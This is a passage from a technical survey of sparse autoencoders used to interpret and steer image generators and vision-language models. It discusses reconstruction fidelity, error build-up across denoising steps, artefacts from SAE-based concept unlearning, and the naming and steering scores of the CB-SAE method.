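Surkov and colleagues tested the reconstructions on pictures generated in one step from 100 prompts. They replaced one block's update with the SAE's reconstruction of it and compared the resulting pictures with the originals. The table shows the results for SAEs with 5,120 concepts, 20 of them active at each position. The pixel difference is the sum of the differences in red, green and blue, so its maximum is 765.

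| Block | Main role | Explained variance | Mean pixel difference | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | Composition | 78.8% | 56.4 | 0.219 |
| mid.0 | Unclear | 66.5% | 37.3 | 0.133 |
| up.0.0 | Local details | 70.6% | 35.7 | 0.130 |
| up.0.1 | Colour, texture and style | 74.2% | 30.3 | 0.110 |

The composition block has the best reconstruction but the largest change in the picture, probably because small errors there can move or resize whole objects. Explained variance is therefore a poor guide to which block an SAE can replace most safely. It is a better guide within a block, since going from 5 to 20 active concepts raised explained variance and lowered both image distances in all four blocks.

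Surkov and colleagues regard the changes as minor but still avoid them when editing. They add a multiple of a concept's direction to the original update, which has the same effect as decoding an edited code and keeping the error term. For the same amount of change to the picture, edits with SAE concepts matched the new prompt better than edits with neurons in eight of nine categories. The exception was deleting objects, where the attempt often moved the object elsewhere.

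GPT-4o described each concept of the composition block from example pictures, and these descriptions were also informative, though far from perfect. When the researchers generated pictures from the 100 prompts closest to a description, the concept was active somewhere in 60% of the pictures, compared with 6% for random prompts.

Other researchers place the SAE elsewhere in a diffusion model. *CASL* (2026) trains an SAE on the U-Net's narrowest layer at one fixed denoising step, while *SAeUron* (2025) encodes activations from the blocks that receive the prompt, at every step. According to *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning* (2026), *Concept Steerers* puts the SAE in the CLIP text encoder, before image generation begins. The text needs encoding only once per image, so the SAE doesn't have to run at each step. The same applies to an SAE in the image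 encoder that feeds a generator such as UnCLIP.

### Errors across denoising steps

Most diffusion models need many steps to turn pure noise into an image. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the current image and the sampler removes some of it. If an autoencoder sits inside the network at every step, an error in the decoded activation changes the noise estimate and thus the next image, which in turn changes the next activation. Errors can therefore build up, as they can when SAEs replace several layers of a language model.

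In a simplified model, each step adds one unit of error and a fixed share of the existing error survives to the next step. If half survives, the total after 20 steps is about 2 units. If 90% survives, it is 8.8. If the network amplifies existing errors by 10% per step, it is 57. Real errors point in different directions and may partly cancel, so the damage from one step doesn't determine the damage from all of them.

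Kulkarni and colleagues limit the problem in DDPM by using the CB-AE only late in generation, when the image is clear enough for its encoder to detect concepts. DDPM numbers its noise levels from 999 (pure noise) down to 0 (a clean image), and the CB-AE is active only below 400, which is about 20 steps of their 50-step sampler. They train it on generated images with noise added, and take the pseudo-labels from the clean versions.

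This arrangement also lets a lot of information bypass the concepts. Diffusion models form the coarse structure of a picture early, so much of it is already in the noisy image when the CB-AE is switched on. Even after that, the sampler carries the current image forward from step to step, and only the noise estimate depends on the code. The CB-AE is a much stricter bottleneck in a GAN, where the head has to generate the whole image from the decoded activation.

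Surkov and colleagues used a single step in their image test, so reconstruction errors could not build up across steps. They also found that, without further training, their SAEs kept a high explained variance over the 4 steps of SDXL Turbo and the 20 steps of the ordinary SDXL model. One dictionary can therefore describe activations at many noise levels, but explained variance doesn't measure how 20 imperfect reconstructions in a row change a picture.

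*TIDE* (2025) reports a cosine similarity of 0.97 between original and decoded activations in diffusion transformers, a newer alternative to the U-Net. For any activation with this similarity, the error is still at least 24% of the original activation's length. Whether an error this large at each step is harmless depends on how it affects the later steps.

In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) record one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six of its 50 steps and fit a linear prediction of each activation from the previous one. Their SAE encodes the first activation together with the prediction errors from the later steps, so its concepts describe what changes over time.

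How well this works depends on whether errors can accumulate. When the researchers rebuilt all six activations from the code alone, an error at one step carried over into every later one, and the SAE explained 47% of the variance, compared with 58% for an SAE trained on the activations themselves. When they supplied the true previous activation at each step, the first SAE did better, explaining 76% at the later steps compared with 72% for the second. The linear predictions alone explained 67%. These tests rebuilt recorded activations without feeding them back into the generator, so they don't measure how much the errors would damage a picture.

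In return, the concepts help show when during generation something enters the image. Yeung and colleagues switched the prompt at one of four points during generation, for instance from "cat" to "tiger". The five concepts that changed most identified the right point 60% of the time. The SAE trained on the activations themselves did so 25% of the time, which is no better than guessing among four points.

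### Strong edits and visual artefacts

Editing can do far more damage than reconstruction. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) examines four SAE methods for stopping a generator from drawing certain objects, such as horses. SAeUron and SAEmnesia multiply the object's concept activations by a negative number and replace the original activation with the decoded result. The other two, one of which uses an SAE for SDXL Turbo, subtract the concept's direction from the original activation.

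A vision-language model found visual artefacts such as grey blobs in 43–61% of the edited pictures, compared with 1–2% of pictures from the unmodified generators. It probably missed many, since in a sample of 150 images it flagged 40% of SAEmnesia's pictures, while a majority of human raters flagged 91%.

Reconstruction error can't be the whole cause, because the methods that keep the original activation and only subtract a direction have the same problem. The edits push activations far outside their normal range. Typical activations have a length of about 100, but some edited ones reach 1,000. Weaker edits cause fewer artefacts but often leave the horse in the picture.

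Cassano and colleagues got better results by using the SAE only to find the object. They replaced the activations at the object's positions with activations from elsewhere in the same picture, which cut the artefact rate to between 8% and 23%. For *SAeUron*, this removed the object almost as often as before (85% of the time, down from 87%). An SAE concept can therefore locate a horse accurately even when setting that concept to strongly negative values ruins the picture, so the effect of such an extreme edit is a poor measure of how much the concept contributed to the original image.

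## Concepts in the image encoder of a generator

Some generators take a picture as input. LLaVA writes an answer to a question about the picture, and UnCLIP draws a similar picture. Both pass the input picture through an *image encoder*, a separate vision network, and generate their output from its activations.

*Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, 2026), by some of the researchers behind the CB-AE, studies SAEs placed in the image encoder. The paper first tests whether each concept has a recognisable name and whether changing the concept changes the output as the name suggests. It proposes the *CB-SAE*, which deletes the concepts that do worst on these tests and adds ones the user chooses.

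In the main experiments, the generator is LLaVA-1.5, and the split point is layer 22 of its image encoder, a version of CLIP. The SAE follows a recipe from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025). It is a Matryoshka SAE with 65,536 concepts, 64 times the number of activation dimensions, and it encodes each position in the picture separately. The original head is a small network that maps the decoded activations into the language model's input space, followed by the language model. The question goes straight to the language model, so the concepts can account only for what the picture contributes to the answer.

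### How CLIP-Dissect names a concept

The names come from a method that Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, developed for ordinary neurons. It needs a collection of pictures and a list of possible names, and has three steps:

1. Use CLIP to score how well each name fits each picture.
2. Run the same pictures through the network and record how strongly each one activates the concept.
3. Choose the name whose CLIP scores best match the concept's activations.

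By default, the third step uses only the 100 pictures that activate the concept most. Roughly, it multiplies together the probabilities that CLIP gives a name on those pictures, then divides by the average of this product over all concepts in the layer. The division keeps very general names from scoring highest for every concept. Suppose there are two pictures, and CLIP gives "animal" a probability of 0.5 on both and "koala" 0.4 on both. The products are 0.25 and 0.16, so "animal" scores higher before the division. But if the averages over all concepts are 0.05 for "animal" and 0.001 for "koala", the ratios are 5 and 160, so "koala" scores higher after it. The method reports the logarithm of this ratio.

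CLIP-Dissect names every concept, even if nothing on the list fits. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore use the strength of the best match, rescaled between 0 and 1, as a measure of interpretability (the *name score*). They consider the names robust because the method combines activations across all images, but its default rule uses only the top 100. A name may therefore fit a concept's strong activations but not its weak ones, as with the Arabic concept that Bricken and colleagues studied.

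Oikarinen and Weng tested their method, CLIP-Dissect, on the last layer of ResNet-50, where each neuron's correct name is its class. When choosing from the 1,000 class names, CLIP-Dissect was correct 95% of the time. Its descriptions were a good match for only 65.5% of 500 randomly chosen neurons.

### Two steering tests

*Steering* means setting a concept activation by hand and decoding the result. Pach and colleagues gave LLaVA a plain white picture and asked for a short love poem. As they raised the value of a "pencil" concept, the poem picked up attributes of pencils, and at the highest values it was only about pencils.

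Kulkarni and colleagues use a version of this test that they can run on every concept. They show LLaVA a white picture, ask it to say in exactly one word what the picture shows, and set one concept to 50 at every position. The other concepts keep their values from the white picture in the *white-image test* and are set to zero in the *unit-vector test*. The steering score is the similarity between LLaVA's word and the concept's name, measured with a sentence-embedding network.

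A low score can mean that the concept has little effect or that its name is wrong. For example, of two concepts named "toiletries", one made LLaVA answer "kitchen" and the other made it answer "strawberry". The "strawberry" concept probably affects the answer, but it may have nothing to do with toiletries.

UnCLIP outputs a picture, so its score uses the vision network DINOv2 to compare that picture with the 16 pictures that activate the concept most. This score doesn't depend on the concept's name. UnCLIP's scores are much higher than LLaVA's, so the two can't be compared directly.

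### Names and effects are nearly unrelated

Kulkarni and colleagues scored all 65,536 concepts, taking the names from Broden, a list of 1,197 visual concepts. They counted a score as high if it was above the average for all concepts.

| | Low steering score | High steering score |
|---|---|---|
| High name score | 19.87% | 18.84% |
| Low name score | 36.26% | 25.03% |

The paper concludes that the vast majority of concepts aren't directly useful for explanation or control. But because the threshold is the average score, many concepts would count as low however good the SAE was. The appendix also reports results with a more meaningful threshold for steering, the average score of CLIP's own neurons. 73% of the concepts score above it, and 29% of all concepts both score above it and have a high name score.

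More surprisingly, the two scores have little to do with each other. Overall, 38.7% of concepts have a high name score and 43.9% have a high steering score. If the scores were independent, 17.0% of concepts would be high on both, and the actual figure is 18.84%. In UnCLIP, 11.9% are high on both, less than the 14.4% expected under independence. A high name score is therefore very weak evidence that a concept will do well in a steering test.

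Only 4 of the 65,536 concepts are never active, although the paper describes concepts with two low scores as largely inactive. These low-scoring concepts seem to matter most for reconstruction. When the researchers set concepts to zero one at a time, reconstruction error rose on average about four times as much for a concept with two low scores as for one with two high scores. Concepts with low name scores account for roughly 90% of the summed increase. This sum ignores interactions between concepts, and a concept that helps rebuild an activation may not affect the answer. Still, an explanation that lists only well-named concepts could leave out much of what the head receives.

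### Does the SAE contain the concept you want?

Kulkarni and colleagues checked how often an SAE lacks a concept that a user needs. They took five lists and counted the entries that CLIP-Dissect assigned to at least one concept.

| List | Entries | Share assigned to a concept |
|---|---|---|
| Broden | 1,197 | 96.3% |
| VLG-CBM's concepts for ImageNet | 4,729 | 72.8% |
| Common English words (short list) | 3,000 | 61.9% |
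| DECIDER's concepts for ImageNet | 7,827 | 55.3% |
| Common English words (long list) | 20,000 | 28.0% |

These figures depend heavily on the list. The same SAE covers 1,153 entries of the shortest list and 5,596 of the longest. Many common words, such as "although", don't describe anything visible, so 28% is better coverage than it seems. Near-synonyms can also lower coverage, because a concept for sofas can be named "sofa" or "couch" but not both. However, the paper mentions no minimum score, so some entries may count as covered even though the match is poor.

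The two ImageNet lists are a fairer test because the SAE was trained on ImageNet pictures, but it still has no concept for 27–45% of their entries.

### Deleting and adding concepts

To build a CB-SAE, Kulkarni and colleagues add each concept's name score to its steering score and keep the 30,000 concepts with the highest totals. They then go through the user's list, here the one from VLG-CBM, and cross out everything that the kept concepts already cover. About 2,170 entries remain, and each becomes a new concept with its own encoder weights and its own direction. The decoded activation is

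ẑ = b + D_kept c_kept + D_new top5(c_new), where c_new = E_new(z − b)

Here b is the SAE's bias, the D's contain the directions of the kept and new concepts, and E_new is the new encoder. The function top5 is the top-k rule with k = 5, so a concept that the new encoder detects has no influence on the output if it ranks sixth or lower.

The SAE's weights stay frozen, and three losses train the new ones:

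| Loss | What it compares | Weights it updates |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | The original activation and the decoded one | New encoder and new decoder |
| Naming | The new concepts' activations and CLIP's scores for their names | New encoder only |
| Cyclic | The same CLIP scores and what the new encoder finds in the decoded activation | New decoder only |

A small version of CLIP supplies the pseudo-labels for the naming loss. The loss cubes the activations and the CLIP scores before comparing them, so that the strongest examples dominate. For example, cubing increases the ratio between values of 0.9 and 0.1 from 9 to 729.

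The cyclic loss is meant to make steering work. If CLIP detects a staircase in an image, the new encoder should still detect "staircase" after decoding. This loss updates only the decoder, because training the encoder on it could make the encoder worse at encoding real activations.

Unlike the CB-AE's edit loss, the cyclic loss is computed without changing a concept or running the generator. It therefore takes little compute, and the same training works for text and image generators. But the decoder may learn directions that the new encoder can detect but that have little effect on the generator's output. In a test on LLaVA-1.5, the cyclic loss raised the steering score by only 2.9%.

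Freezing the SAE's weights also doesn't keep its code the same, because under a top-k rule, deleting some concepts lets others into the top k. The appendix describes a CB-SAE built from an ordinary top-k SAE, in which 52,965 of the 65,536 concepts were never active. After the deletions, every remaining concept was active on some input, so at least 17,000 of them must have been inactive before. Those concepts presumably had no meaningful names when the researchers decided what to keep.

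### Results in three generators

Kulkarni and colleagues also tested LLaVA-MORE, which uses DINOv2 as its image encoder, and UnCLIP, which combines CLIP with a version of Stable Diffusion. The first number in each table cell is for the ordinary SAE, and the second is for the CB-SAE.

| Generator | Name score | Monosemanticity | Unit-vector steering | White-image steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.154, 0.244 | 0.517, 0.556 | 0.198, 0.261 | 0.203, 0.250 |
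| LLaVA-MORE | 0.194, 0.291 | 0.553, 0.598 | 0.179, 0.192 | 0.177, 0.189 |
| UnCLIP | 0.058, 0.092 | 0.540, 0.594 | 0.642, 0.659 | 0.654, 0.664 |

Steering improves by an average of 27.5% over the two tests for LLaVA-1.5 but only 2.1% for UnCLIP. The paper reports 14.0% for LLaVA-MORE, which is the sum of the two gains (7.3% and 6.8%) instead of their average. The correct figure is 7.0%, which lowers the average over all three generators from the 14.5% given in the abstract to about 12%.

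In an article from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where several of the researchers work, one of them says the technique will work for any multimodal foundation model. It can probably be applied to most such models, but these results give little idea of how much it would help. A concept that steers one generator well may not steer another. For 1,329 added concepts that LLaVA-1.5 and UnCLIP share, the correlation between their steering scores is only 0.06. The two generators use different versions and layers of CLIP, which may partly explain the low correlation.

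A breakdown for LLaVA-1.5 shows where the gains come from:

| Concepts | Name score | Unit-vector steering | White-image steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole SAE | 0.154 | 0.198 | 0.203 |
| Deleted | 0.084 | 0.144 | 0.162 |
| Kept | 0.238 | 0.263 | 0.252 |
| Added | 0.323 | 0.231 | 0.219 |
| Whole CB-SAE | 0.244 | 0.261 | 0.250 |

The gain in steering comes entirely from deleting concepts with low scores, which raises the average of those that remain. The added concepts lower that average slightly, but they steer better than the average concept in the original SAE and cover things that the kept concepts miss. A user who needs one of those things may be happy to have a concept for it, even if that concept works less well than the best of the SAE's own.

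The name score rises by 50–59% in the three generators, but *monosemanticity* rises by only 8–10%. Monosemanticity measures how similar the pictures that activate a concept are to each other, according to DINOv2, without using names. The paper's reported 32.1% gain in interpretability is an average of the two measures, so most of it comes from the name score, which relies on CLIP. When Pach and colleagues showed people the top pictures for two concepts and asked which set was more focused on one thing, the answers agreed with the monosemanticity score 79% of the time.

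### CLIP as teacher and examiner

Kulkarni and colleagues used a small CLIP model (ViT-B/16) to produce the training labels for the added concepts, and a larger one (ViT-L/14) to choose the names and calculate the name scores. They used the larger model to make the evaluation fairer, but it isn't an independent check, and it seems to be the LLaVA-1.5 encoder that the SAE is meant to explain.

The appendix repeats the scoring with five models from outside the original CLIP family, such as SigLIP and Perception Encoder. The CB-SAE's name score is 51–58% higher than the SAE's with each of them, so the result doesn't depend on one model. However, all five learned to match pictures with text, so they may share some of CLIP's labelling mistakes, which were serious in the tests by Schmalwasser and colleagues. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that their approach depends on CLIP-Dissect giving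 accurate names. Asking people to judge a sample of the names would help check their accuracy.

### Fidelity after the deletions

Deleting more than half of an SAE's concepts should make its reconstructions worse, and the added concepts are meant to compensate. The appendix tests whether they do by passing decoded activations through the rest of CLIP and classifying ImageNet pictures zero-shot. Accuracy is 74.07% with the original SAE and 73.78% with the CB-SAE. It fell to 70.99% when the researchers chose which concepts to keep by steering score alone.

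The CB-SAE therefore does little additional damage by this measure. But the appendix doesn't give CLIP's accuracy without any SAE, so the total drop in accuracy is unknown. Models with the same accuracy can also give different answers. The test also uses CLIP's own last layers as the head instead of LLaVA's language model or UnCLIP's image generator.

Neither the paper nor its appendix compares the generators' ordinary outputs with and without the CB-SAE. A simple test would be to ask LLaVA questions about real photographs and count how often its answer changes when the decoded activations, with no concepts altered, replace the originals. For UnCLIP, one could generate each picture twice from the same random numbers, once with the original activations and once with the decoded ones. *Line of Sight* reports only a slight drop in accuracy when an SAE replaced activations at image tokens alone,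 which is encouraging, but it used a different model and SAE.

### What a concept can do and what it did

A steering test shows that a concept can produce a certain output. To explain an answer about a real photograph, we need to know how the concept affected that answer at the value it had for that photograph.

In the running made-up example, the third concept was inactive, so it contributed 0 to the score of 5.6. In a unit-vector test, setting it to 50 would give a score of 0.7 × 50 + 0.5 = 35.5. The concept would easily pass the test, although it played no part in the original prediction.

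The unit-vector test can also miss important concepts. It works like the insertion rule for contributions but always uses a value of 50, so it would assign no contribution to "wheels" in the earlier truck example.

The activations in these tests are also very unusual. In the unit-vector test, LLaVA's language model receives the same vector at every position in the picture, which no ordinary photograph would produce. The white-image test is a little more natural, but a blank picture has no objects that could also influence the answer, so a concept that changes the answer there might not change it on a busy street scene.

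Pach and colleagues also tested ten concepts on 1,000 real photographs from ImageNet. They set each concept to 100 in turn and asked for a one-word description of the picture, then used CLIP to compare that word with the pictures that activate the concept most. Steering raised the average similarity from 0.211 to 0.263, not far below the 0.283 for ImageNet pictures and their correct class names. So steering can work on real pictures too, but this experiment still measures the effect of adding a concept.

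Their other experiment comes closer to explaining an answer. LLaVA described a photograph of a cutting board with knives and strawberries. As the researchers lowered the "knife" concept, LLaVA first called the knives wooden utensils and then stopped mentioning them, but it kept describing the board and the strawberries. This suggests that the concept carries information about the knives in that photograph. But the researchers lowered its value below zero, which removes the concept and also moves the activation in the opposite direction. Setting the concept to zero and measuring how much less likely LLaVA becomes to write "knives" would give a better estimate of its contribution.
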